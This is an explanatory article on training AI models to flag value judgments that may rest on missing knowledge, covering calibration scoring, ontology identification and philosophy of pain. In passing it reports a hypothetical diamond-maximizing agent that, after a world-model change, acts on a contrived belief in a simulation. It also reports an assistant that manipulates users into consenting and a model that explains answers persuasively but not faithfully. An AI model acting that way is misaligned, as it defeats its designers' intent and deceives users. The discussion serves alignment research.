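# Training AI Models to Flag That Their Value Concepts May Rest on Missing Knowledge

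## What it means for a value concept to rest on missing knowledge

Value concepts, such as harm, health, person and consent, are the concepts people use to judge what is good, bad, permitted or owed. Applying them takes factual knowledge as well as values. To call a medicine harmful, for example, a doctor has to know something about what it does in the body. When the doctor lacks that knowledge, or nobody has it, a sincere and careful judgment can be wrong in a way that greater moral seriousness would not correct.

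AI language models now routinely make value judgments when people ask about drugs, pets, contracts and each other. They learned their value concepts from human writing, so they probably share many of its blind spots. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, have asked what happens to a system's goals when its understanding of the world changes. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have long studied whether a forecaster, human or machine, can tell how likely it is to be wrong. Both lines of research bear on whether a model could be trained to recognize when one of its value judgments depends on knowledge it lacks, and to say so only when it matters. No established method achieves all of this.

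### The mirror-imaged dog

A thought experiment from an online discussion among alignment researchers illustrates the difficulty. A robotic surgeon operates on a pet dog and turns its entire body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The heart still pumps and the lungs still fill. When the owner asks whether the dog is healthy, anyone who judges by the organs will say yes, but the dog then starves.

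The reason is chirality, or molecular handedness. Many molecules come in two forms that, like left and right gloves, have the same parts in the same order but can't be rotated into each other. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Digestive enzymes fit molecules of the usual form, so the mirrored dog, whose enzymes are also mirrored, would need mirrored meat. A few substances, such as water and the amino acid glycine, are their own mirror images, so the dog could still use them, but it couldn't live on them alone.

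The case gets harder if the judge has never heard of molecular handedness. Even an autopsy would not help much, because every organ would look healthy. The heart would be on the wrong side, but people born with reversed organs mostly live ordinary lives, so a vet who noticed would, if anything, have reason to be reassured. The example was first used in an argument about whether a system can know where its concepts stop applying, but it is equally useful for defining some terms.

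The value concept here is "healthy." The judge's ontology is the set of things, properties and variables the judge uses to represent the world. It includes organs, blood, temperature and appetite, among other things, but not handedness. This omission did no harm before the operation, because in every dog the judge had met, sound organs went together with being able to live on dog food, so judging health by the organs gave the right answer. After the surgery, the dog had sound organs but could not live on dog food, and the judge's concept of health did not include the variable that made the difference.

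### Three kinds of gap

Ignorance of a fact that matters to a value judgment comes in different depths, and a kitchen supplies an example of each.

A cook is about to serve peanut sauce and wonders whether it will harm a guest. The cook knows what a peanut allergy is but has not asked whether the guest has one. The guest's allergy status is an unmeasured fact, because the cook's ontology already includes the variable and lacks only its value. The cook can probably find out by asking the guest.

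The same cook lowers a live lobster into boiling water and wonders whether that is cruel. Much depends on whether the lobster feels pain. Lobster pain is an unsettled variable, because the cook knows what is in doubt but there is no agreed account of what makes a nervous system feel anything and no instrument that measures feeling. Many of the hardest cases like this concern phenomenal knowledge, which is knowledge of what an experience is like for the one who has it.

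A cook in 1800 called milk wholesome if it smelled fresh. Some of that milk carried the bacteria that cause tuberculosis, which Robert Koch identified in 1882. The microbe was a missing variable for the cook, who had no concept of disease-causing microbes and so could not wonder whether the milk contained any.

These terms describe a relation between a judge and a fact, and the relation can change while the fact stays the same. For a vet in 1800, the handedness of the mirrored dog's molecules was a missing variable. In 1848 Louis Pasteur sorted crystals of a tartaric acid salt into left-handed and right-handed ones and proposed that their molecules differed in the same way. Chemists in the 1850s could therefore name the property, but they had no settled account of the structure behind it until Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel each proposed one in 1874. For a vet today who knows some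 chemistry but has not tested the dog's proteins, their handedness is an unmeasured fact.

What a sensible judge should do also depends on the kind of knowledge that is missing. An unmeasured fact should be measured. An unsettled variable calls for research, and for a policy on how to treat lobsters in the meantime. When a variable is missing, the judge can't name a test to run and can only take general precautions, such as going slowly, starting on a small scale and watching for anything odd.

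None of the three covers a judge who has the knowledge but fails to use it. A present-day language model has almost certainly read about chirality. If an owner described the operation and the model answered that the dog sounded fine, the model would have failed to consider an ordinary question, such as whether the dog could still digest its food. Its ontology would not be at fault. It would need to think for longer and then tell the owner the answer, and a warning about the limits of knowledge would be a poor substitute. In practice, it may be hard to tell from outside whether a model lacked a concept or had it and did not use it.

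### Missing knowledge and moral disagreement

Two people share an old dog with a painful illness. They agree on the diagnosis, how long the dog is likely to live, how much pain the drugs will take away, and what treatment costs. One thinks they should have the dog put down this week, and the other thinks that would be wrong. This is an ordinary moral disagreement, which more medical facts would not resolve.

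A rough test for telling such a dispute from a gap in knowledge is whether the judge's verdict changes when the judge learns the fact but keeps the same values. An owner who learns that the mirrored dog cannot digest anything on Earth would immediately stop calling it "healthy", without having to revise any value. The owner already cared about the dog staying alive, and handedness matters only because it affects that.

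Many real disputes mix questions of fact with questions of value. Two people who disagree about boiling lobsters may differ about whether lobsters feel pain, about how much a lobster's pain should count, or both. New knowledge could settle the first disagreement without changing the second. The article *ontology identification* gives an example of a question that could remain after the facts are settled. Even if we knew all the facts about chimpanzees, including which brain regions they have, how large these are, that they can plan and empathize, and that they lack recursive language, it would still be open whether the category "person", which governs how much people care about someone, should include a creature with some parts of a human mind but not others. This question hardly came up in that form until people learned to think of minds as having parts, but more knowledge of the same kind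 will not answer it.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that when people meet a sufficiently novel situation, how they revise their concepts depends on their values. If so, the test of keeping the values fixed and adding the missing fact does not always give a single verdict, because those values may never have had to cover a case like this one. The post doesn't prove its claim, but the chimpanzee case makes it easy to believe. The dog case is easier because almost everyone who hears the missing fact draws the same conclusion. A statement that a judgment might change should therefore say whether the new fact would overturn the verdict for nearly everyone or reopen the question.

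### What a flag contains

From here on, a flag is a statement that a particular value judgment could change if some missing knowledge became available. A complete flag includes the judgment, the value concept it relies on, the kind of gap in knowledge, the probability that the judgment would change, and what would settle whether it should.

Suppose that the judge of the mirrored dog is an AI model that knows as much biology as a vet in 1800. It cannot mention handedness. It could still write this:

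> The dog looks healthy, since every organ is sound. But "healthy" also means that the dog will go on living as dogs do, and nobody has watched an animal live after this operation. There is about a 20% chance that the verdict will change within a month because of something about the reflected body that has no name yet. It most likely involves how the body deals with things from outside, such as food. I suggest feeding the dog its usual diet and weighing it every day for two weeks.

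The flag identifies the kind of gap (a missing variable) and where to look, without guessing what the variable is. The proposed test is easy to run and would catch the problem even if the person weighing the dog had no idea why it was losing weight. One dog is not enough evidence to show whether 20% is the right number.

Compare a disclaimer for the same case:

> The dog appears healthy. Please note that health is complex, that scientific knowledge is limited and that future findings could change this assessment.

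All of this is true, but the problem is that it would be equally true of a spaniel that had just had its claws trimmed. The mirrored dog's owner learns no more from it than the spaniel's owner does, and neither has a reason to act.

The probability can mean either the chance that the judgment will change by a certain date or the chance that it would change if the missing knowledge ever arrived. For the dog, the two are nearly the same, since the scales will show the trouble within weeks. For the lobster, they are very different. Someone might think it 40% likely that a full understanding of pain would lead people to condemn boiling lobsters, but only 2% likely that anyone will reach that understanding in the next ten years. Both kinds of estimate are useful, but only the one with a date is sure to reach a point when it can be checked.

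### Scoring flags

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate, so testing a model's flags requires many of them and a record of which judgments changed. The test should measure both calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often judgments change. For example, about one in five of the judgments it gives a 20% chance of changing should change. A model discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the judgments that change than to those that do not.

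Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measure discrimination with the area under the ROC curve, a common measure, which they use to assess predictions of whether answers to factual questions are correct. Applied to flags, it is the probability that a randomly chosen judgment that changed had a higher number on it than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

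The Brier score takes in both properties at once. It is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of judgments, pᵢ is the stated probability that judgment i will change, and yᵢ is 1 if it changed and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

In a hypothetical set of a hundred value judgments, later knowledge overturns fifty. Three models estimate beforehand how likely each judgment is to be overturned. The first assigns 50% to every judgment. The second assigns 90% to half of the judgments and 10% to the rest, and 45 of the first group and 5 of the second are overturned. The third assigns 2% to every judgment that will be overturned and 1% to every judgment that will not.

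| Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Area under the ROC curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% always | perfectly | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | perfectly | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2% or 1% | badly | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The model that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated but, like the empty disclaimer, useless. It gives the mirrored dog and the trimmed spaniel the same number, so nobody can use it to decide which animal to watch. The model that outputs 2% or 1% sorts every case correctly but is poorly calibrated. Its numbers are so low that an owner who took them at face value would ignore every warning.

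The Brier score is commonly split into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating the cases, plus a term that depends only on how common changes are. With fifty changes in a hundred, that last term is 0.25. The constant forecaster has no penalty and no credit, so its score is 0.25. The 90%-or-10% forecaster also has no penalty, but its credit of 0.16 lowers its score to 0.09. A Brier score can therefore improve through better calibration or better separation, and Terven and colleagues caution that an improvement does not by itself demonstrate better calibration.

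The half-and-half setting makes the Brier score look more informative than it would be in everyday use, where most value judgments probably do not rest on anything undiscovered. If only two in a hundred change, a model that puts 2% on every case gets a Brier score of 0.0196, and a model that puts 0% on every case, and so never flags any, gets 0.0200. Both scores look far better than those in the table, and they barely differ. When changes are rare, a Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant guess on the same cases, and the ranking measure is more informative.

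### How a language model learns

Developers can use scores of this kind to grade a finished model or to help shape one. A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. In pretraining, the network makes these predictions across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the pieces that actually came next. Most of the model's facts and concepts come from this stage. A model pretrained only on texts from before 1848 would have no sentences about molecular handedness to learn from.

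Fine-tuning continues training a model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. Terven and colleagues, for instance, had an existing model, Qwen3-14B, produce four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. They marked each answer right or wrong and trained a small add-on to predict the marks from the question and the answer.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. In one of the settings that Terven and colleagues used, a correct answer scored 0.25, a mistake scored -0.75, and "I don't know" scored 0. Answering therefore scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model that can estimate that chance has an incentive to say "I don't know" when it is lower.

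Both methods need correct answers to check against. Trivia questions have them, and the cook can get one by asking the guest about the possible allergy. Nobody yet knows the answer for the lobster. When a variable is missing, the trainer can't write the question, let alone the answer, unless the trainer already knows something the model does not.

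## What happens to a value concept when the world model changes

When people gain the missing knowledge and find that the world contains different things than they thought, they have to work out what an old value concept now covers. They mostly do this without noticing. An AI system whose designers wrote its goal in terms of the old ontology may not be able to do it at all. Alignment researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the problem of finding, in an agent's changing world model, the things its designers wanted its goals to be about.

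### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital chose diamond because it seems easy to define, unlike human happiness. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Even this goal is hard to give to an agent that may believe any computable explanation of its sensory data. A program that predicts every picture from the agent's webcam may well contain a detailed model of the world, but the programmers don't know how the program represents anything, so they can't write a rule for finding the diamonds in it. Arbital therefore describes programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and let the agent consider only universes of classical atoms. In the agent's model, each atom has a type number, 6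 for carbon, and a list of its bonds. The goal becomes a count of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The programmers also fix how simulated light on a simulated webcam corresponds to the pictures the agent receives.

Then the agent finds evidence for nuclei and quantum mechanics. If it could adopt the new physics but kept its old counting rule, it would find no type-6 atoms anywhere, since the new model has only quantum fields. Every plan would score zero, including one that filled the galaxy with diamonds. Its choices would then depend entirely on any remaining belief in the old physics. If it gave 99.9% probability to quantum worlds and 0.1% to atomic worlds, it would choose actions based only on the atomic worlds, because all its actions score the same in the quantum worlds.

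The agent in the example can represent only atomic universes, so it has to explain the quantum data with atoms alone. The simplest explanation is that its universe contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital offers no guess about what that would look like.

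The agent could not detect the error from anything it sees. The giant computer simulates quantum physics correctly, so the agent predicts its experiments correctly and would pass any calibration test based on those predictions. The programmers might grow suspicious if they saw how contrived the agent's best hypothesis had become, but the agent has no simpler hypothesis to compare it with.

A commenter on the article considers the problem an artifact of the toy example, because hardly anyone would give a real AI system its values by writing down what a diamond is in a hand-built model. A system that learned what "diamond" refers to from its perceptions could relearn it the same way after its model of physics changed. This objection seems right about language models, which learn their concepts from text and have no list of atom types. It rules out the absurd outcome in which a diamond stops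 counting as one because it contains protons. It helps less with cases that none of the system's examples covered, which are the ones that need a flag. According to Arbital, a realistic agent is likely to run into the difficulty well before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent the diamonds it already understood.

### Carrying a goal across by the best fit

A person who learns nuclear physics still calls a diamond a diamond, but now thinks of a carbon atom as something with six protons in its nucleus. This is rebinding, which means attaching an old value concept to the items of a new ontology. According to Arbital, there is no known general formula for it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2018; first published in 2011) gives a procedure for very small worlds.

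In these worlds, an agent is in one of a finite number of hidden states. It chooses an action, moves to its next state with some probability, and gets a sensor reading that depends on the state. Its utility function, which gives each state a number for how good it is, covers only the states of the old model. When the agent switches to a new model, de Blanc looks for a map from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

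To choose the map, de Blanc asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Let f be the map from new states to old ones and g a second map in the opposite direction. For each action x, the table T₀ˣ gives the old model's probabilities for the next state, and T₁ˣ gives the new model's. A₀ and A₁ hold the probabilities of the sensor readings. The best maps are the ones that minimize

misfit = Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ g T₀ˣ f) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ f T₁ˣ g)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ f) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ g)

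D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly the probabilities in Q approximate those in P. It is zero when they are identical, and here it is summed over all states. Read from right to left, the product g T₀ˣ f translates a new state into old ones, predicts the result of the action in the old model, and translates the prediction back. The misfit is small if translating into the other model, predicting there, and translating back gives nearly the same predictions as staying within one model.

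In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that a corridor has four locations, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc started a simple search ten times from random maps, improving each in small steps, and kept the best result, which the table below shows. The third column shows de Blanc's goal. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc did not consider, standing in the second location from the left.

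| New location | Old location it maps to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is second from left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. For the other goal, the middle location gets half credit. That may be reasonable, but nobody decided whether it should, and an agent that just used these numbers would never mention that there had been a question.

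The search always produces a map, even when the new model is unrelated to the old one. Suppose the new model described the weather instead of corridors, but happened to have two actions and three sensor readings. The procedure would still find a best map, and the agent would use it to assign utility to rain. The only sign of a problem would be how poorly the map fit, and de Blanc sets no level of misfit above which the agent should reject the map or ask for help.

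Such a level would be hard to choose. The misfit is a sum over states and actions, so it tends to be larger for larger models. It may also be high only because the search got stuck, as happened in some of de Blanc's ten runs. And the formula has no term for what the agent values. In the corridor, the misfit can't be zero, because the old model predicts three steps from end to end and the new one predicts four, but this doesn't matter to an agent that wants to stand at the right end. A difference that someone cares about a great deal could also produce only a tiny misfit.

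The procedure also requires the new model, so it helps only after a discovery. However, De Blanc suggests that a programmer could describe a family of possible ontologies, with a probability for each, and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. De Blanc doesn't use the translations to produce warnings, but someone could. If ontologies with a combined probability of 20% reversed a verdict, the agent could report a 20% chance that the verdict would change. That figure would cover only the ontologies the programmer had thought of, so it might work for an unsettled variable but not for a missing one, which would be outside the family.

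### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Once the diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it can distinguish kinds of carbon. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it is somewhat heavier and radioactive, and half of any quantity of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Should a diamond made of carbon-14 count?

The old goal doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as diamond material, because the people who wrote it didn't know about neutrons. An agent that cared about hardness and sparkle would probably count it, while one that wanted its diamonds to last forever would not, since carbon-14 decays. De Blanc's method would probably map both kinds of carbon to the old "carbon" with very little misfit, because they behave so similarly in chemical reactions. The agent would then count carbon-14 as diamond material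 without anyone having considered whether it should.

Rebinding a value concept to a new world model is itself a value judgment. Arbital uses chimpanzees as an example. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of the parts of a mind has to decide which parts are required. A definition that requires planning and empathy probably includes chimpanzees, but one that also requires recursive language excludes them. Whoever writes the definition therefore decides how much to care about chimpanzees, perhaps while thinking only of humans.

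Arbital suggests separating the part of the problem that can be handled mechanically from the part that can't. An agent might rebind "carbon" to at least the ordinary kind, keep making diamonds from it, and ask its programmers about edge cases such as carbon-14, though it may need to rebind "programmer" as well. Similarly, a model that flags its judgments could stand by its verdict in ordinary cases and flag only those where the new ontology draws a distinction that the old concept lacked. This would at least limit the number of flags.

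### Hidden natures and open questions

Philosophers have given different accounts of how a word gets its reference. The accounts differ on whether the discovery of carbon-14 showed what people had meant by "carbon" all along or left them to choose whether the word included it. What a model should flag about a value concept therefore depends on which account is used.

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a completely different chemical composition. He argued that a visitor from Earth in 1750 who called this liquid "water" would have been wrong, even though no one at the time could have detected the difference. On this account, "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in our own lakes, and people can use the word for centuries before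 they find out what that nature is. Philosophers call a kind defined by its underlying nature a natural kind.

Friedrich Waismann (1945), in *Verifiability*, held that most of our concepts for things in the world have an "open texture," meaning that our criteria for applying them can't cover every situation that might turn up. He asked what we would say about a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but gave off a new kind of radiation. Our present use of "gold" doesn't settle whether this substance is gold, so we would have to decide if we ever came across it.

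Suppose a model calls some milk wholesome and flags that this judgment may rest on missing knowledge. If "wholesome" works like Putnam's "water," the flag should mean that the judgment may already be false. The cook in 1800 was in this position, since we would say that milk full of tuberculosis bacteria was unwholesome even before Koch identified them. The probability in the flag is the chance that the judgment is wrong now, and a discovery would settle whether it is.

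When a concept has an open texture, current usage does not settle whether it applies in some cases, as seems true of "person" and chimpanzees. In such a case, it would be misleading for the model to flag that it might be mistaken, because there is not yet a right answer. A correct flag would instead state that the case is unsettled, describe the kind of finding that would force a decision, and include an estimate of how people would decide. Different groups might decide differently, so anyone scoring the flag would have to specify in advance whose decision counts.

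Putnam's account still leaves some choices open, because a sample can have more than one underlying nature. Ordinary lakes contain traces of heavy water, which is made of hydrogen and oxygen but has an extra neutron in each hydrogen atom. A mammal dies if heavy water replaces about half the water in its body. A chemist has good reason to call heavy water "water" because of its composition, but its toxicity gives someone filling a dog's bowl good reason not to.

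It can be hard to tell which account fits a particular value concept. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, describes an AI assistant that has learned to get its users' consent, in the sense of explicit approval, before it does anything important. It then becomes so good at building rapport that users approve actions they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri argues that "consent" has split into explicit approval and a choice free of manipulation, and that the assistant's designers could not have encoded this distinction because it did not yet exist. This seems doubtful. English courts were setting aside gifts and contracts for undue influence long before computers existed, often because one party had exploited the other's trust. A lawyer would probably say that the manipulated users had never properly consented, and that the designers had left out something people already knew.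 Spizzirri's other example is more convincing. A designer who asked for "transparency," and took it to mean clear explanations, might not have considered a machine that explained its answers clearly and persuasively but not in a way that reflected how it reached them.

The consent case also differs from carbon-14 because the circumstances of consent have changed, rather than our knowledge of what it is made of. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats ontology identification as a collection of problems for this kind of reason. Some come from a change in the level of detail, as when atoms turn out to have parts, and others from a change in the physical or social context. A method that works well for neutrons might therefore not help with consent.

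### Concepts that survive a change of ontology

Some concepts survive a scientific revolution mostly intact. Engineers still talk about temperature, although physicists have replaced almost everything people once believed about heat. If we knew in advance which concepts would last, a model could flag only the others.

*The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 post by alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes why this is difficult. People care about things they infer rather than directly observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. Statisticians call these latent variables. People want the stranger to actually be happy, not just to believe that the stranger is. But "happy" is a variable in their own model of the world, and an AI with a better model might have no such variable. If the AI relies on the human model, it may predict badly, and if it relies on its own, the thing it is supposed to promote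 may be undefined.

Wentworth's most awkward case is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, a good method for matching concepts should report that it has found no match, but de Blanc's procedure would still match ghosts to something. Trees are easier to match. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree reveals much about the next, which would give it reason to form a concept of trees.

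Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea about trees into a theorem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Alice knows its value, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, and X₂ carries none about X₁.
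- Redundancy: Alice can work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions in a container of gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any two well-separated parts of the gas, and once you know that reading, learning how the molecules move in one part barely helps you predict how they move in the other.

According to the theorem, if Alice's variable is natural, anyone can calculate it from Bob's variables, as long as those fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. This is because Alice's variable can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so it is information that the two share. Bob's variables account for everything the two share, so they must contain this information too.

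Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, since either one trivially accounts for the connection between them. So for Alice's guarantee to hold for every possible Bob, her variable must be recoverable from each part alone.

The result allows for some error. In one example, Carol starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, unless the coin is very close to fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that a person who thinks only in terms of the coin's exact bias can recover Carol's cruder concept,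 "mostly heads," with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

Many concepts are looser than this. The temperature of a bathroom may affect both whether the mirror fogs and whether someone's skin has goose pimples, but neither observation gives the exact temperature. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, tried to prove that whenever a loose natural latent of this kind exists, so does a strict one that either observation nearly determines. In the bathroom, the strict latent would be roughly whether the temperature is above or below the point at which the mirror fogs. One step of the proof was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The result is only partly reassuring for value concepts, because the version that is sure to carry over may be coarser than the one people care about.

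*Condensation* introduces Sam Eisenstat's related theory of how a learner should choose its latent variables. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects the theorem to AI systems more directly. If a human concept is natural, we may be able to infer something about what a neural network represents internally without first decoding the whole network.

These guarantees assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts and make the same predictions about them. The theorem tolerates small failures of mediation and redundancy, but even a small disagreement in predictions can sometimes break the guarantees. This limitation is serious here, since new knowledge often matters because it changes predictions. A natural latent also doesn't always exist. If the gas is hot at one end and cold at the other, no single temperature can be read from both ends. Finally, the theorem shows only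 that a translation exists. Alice and Bob still have to find it, and the variable they recover may not be the one people value.

The mirror-imaged dog falls outside the guarantee for much the same reason as the unevenly heated gas: the condition of its organs and its weight no longer indicate the same thing about its health. A model could check for such disagreements among the usual signs of a value concept, but it would have to keep tracking more than one sign, and it would detect nothing until the dog began to lose weight.

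## What an AI may lack about experience and the mechanisms of mind

Many judgments about harm and cruelty depend on whether something hurts and how much. Nobody can see a dog's pain the way they can see that it is losing weight, but people at least know what pain is like because they have felt it. A language model that learned about pain from text may not know this, and philosophers disagree about what someone in that position would be missing.

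### What Mary learns when she burns her hand

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known version of the problem in 1982. In it, a scientist named Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about color vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

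In a survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, 82% of respondents said that Mary would not know what it is like to see red while she was still in the room. Jackson's conclusion that the world is not entirely physical is much more contested, and he abandoned it himself in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. The case for a flag depends little on that conclusion, but it does depend on whether someone can have a complete description of an experience and still not know something that bears on its value.

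Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* retells the story of Mary with pain as the experience she lacks. This Mary was born with congenital insensitivity to pain, a real condition in which a person feels no bodily pain. She learns everything about the physiology of pain, develops a cure, takes it, and then burns her hand.

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone in this position gains moral knowledge as well. She learns what pain is like, but also that it is bad and that we should not inflict it on others. In outline, the argument runs like this:

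1. Before the burn, Mary can know every physical fact about pain, and also that people hate it and go to great lengths to avoid it.
2. When she burns her hand, she learns that pain is bad and that there is reason to avoid it.
3. If the badness of pain were only a matter of what people want, she would have known about it already.
4. So the badness of pain is not only a matter of what people want.

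Kahane argues mainly against internalism about practical reason, the view that what you have reason to do depends on what you already want, or would want if you thought clearly. The argument also poses a problem for other theories on which value comes from people's attitudes.

An internalist could reply that the burn gives Mary a strong new desire for the pain to stop, and that this desire creates a new reason rather than revealing one she already had. This seems a fair account of her own pain. But Kahane's argument also requires her to learn something about other people's pain, which existed before she had any feelings about it. The internalist can say that she already knew all about their pain and has only now started to care, and it is hard to tell by reflection alone which description is right.

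If Kahane is right, we cannot always test for missing knowledge by adding the missing fact and keeping the judge's values fixed. Mary lacks knowledge of a value, and she could not gain it without her values changing.

Suppose a clinic asks a language model whether to set a man's broken finger now without anesthetic or wait an hour until anesthetic is available, and the model recommends waiting. On Kahane's view, a model that has never felt pain knows that people call this pain bad but lacks the knowledge the man will have when someone pulls on his finger. The model should flag that it has taken the badness of pain on trust. The probability that its recommendation would change can still be low, because pain probably is bad.

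### Narrower claims about what feeling pain teaches

Lee's *Metaethical Experientialism* defends the view that what an experience is like explains how good or bad it is. On this view, anyone who knows how extreme pain feels is in a position to know that it is bad. This contradicts the widely held principle that no ethical conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises. Lee invites doubters to heat a skillet for three minutes, press a hand against it for several seconds, and ask themselves whether anyone having that experience would be having a bad one.

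The skillet example won't persuade a determined skeptic, and Lee doesn't claim it will. He starts from the view and asks whether any objection forces us to give it up. One of his replies bears directly on language models. Someone might think of pain only by its function, as the state that injuries cause and that makes creatures pull away. That person can think and talk about pain, but Lee argues that this concept is probably not enough to work out that pain is bad. The same goes for someone who knows pain only as a pattern of brain activity. Lee adds that such a person can't learn that pain is bad in this way, which leaves open that they could be told.

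Lee limits his view to the value of experiences, and he suspects that other theories may be true of what people owe each other. He also thinks that knowing what an experience is like gives you only a rough idea of how good or bad it is. A model that accepted his view would flag its estimate of how bad the pain in the finger would be, but not its belief that the clinic needs the man's consent.

Mørch's own argument is that someone who knows how pain feels understands why people avoid it. She imagines that Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it, steps on a nail. According to Mørch, Maya can immediately predict from this one experience that she and everyone else will try to avoid the feeling unless they have some other reason to put up with it. Explaining a physical law by a deeper one always leaves the question of why the deeper law holds, but Maya needs no further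 explanation of why people avoid pain.

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, report feeling pain that doesn't bother them, which seems to be a counterexample to Mørch's claim. Mørch follows Nikola Grahek, who concluded that ordinary pain combines a sensation with a feeling of unpleasantness, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensation. She therefore limits her claim to ordinary pain.

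A language model has read so many sentences about people avoiding pain that it can probably predict this behavior at least as well as Maya. On Mørch's view it would still not grasp why people avoid pain, but this would show only in unusual cases, such as asymbolia. Mitchell points out in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* that people with asymbolia still seem to register damage to their bodies, although nothing about the experience itself seems bad for them. A model that had learned to treat pain as a damage signal would overestimate how much they suffer. Its flag should therefore cover cases in which injury and distress might not occur together. Today's models have read about asymbolia, but a model trained only on texts written before doctors described it would not have.

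### Replies on which a model would be missing less

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that when Mary first sees red, she gains the ability to recognize, remember and imagine it, but learns no new fact. Lewis gave the example that someone who has tasted Vegemite can easily predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. If this view is right, Mary's books could have contained every fact and still not given her these abilities, just as reading about cycling doesn't teach someone to ride a bicycle.

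Critics have tried to separate the knowledge from the abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Earl Conee's example of Martha, who is very good at imagining shades between two she has seen. When someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red, she becomes able to imagine it, but until she does so, she doesn't seem to know what it is like. Mørch argues that an ability can't explain why people avoid pain either, though she concedes that Lewis's reply may work better against Kahane. Perhaps Mary gains only an ability to condemn pain with feeling.

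If Lewis is right, a text-trained model lacks no fact about the broken finger, so it would be wrong to flag that a missing fact might overturn its verdict. It may still judge severity poorly, because people often estimate how much something will hurt by imagining it. The model should say that it made its estimate without imagining the pain, and suggest asking someone who has had a finger set.

Many philosophers who think the world is entirely physical prefer a different reply, that Mary comes to know an old fact through a new concept. A man with amnesia could read in a newspaper that John is in Amsterdam, and only later realize that he is John and so is in Amsterdam himself. He has learned something, but no new fact about where anyone is. Similarly, Mary already knew about the brain state that is the experience of red, and now she can also think of it as "this". Opponents answer that a new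 concept must pick out its object by some property, and that Mary may not have known the experience had that property.

On this account, a model could know all the facts about pain and still be unable to tell that a description of nerve activity and a description of a feeling refer to the same thing. People have already made this connection for a broken finger, because thousands of patients have described how it feels. But if a new drug produced an unfamiliar pattern of nerve activity, the model might know the pattern in detail without being able to tell whether it was agony. It should then flag that no one has yet reported how the pattern feels.

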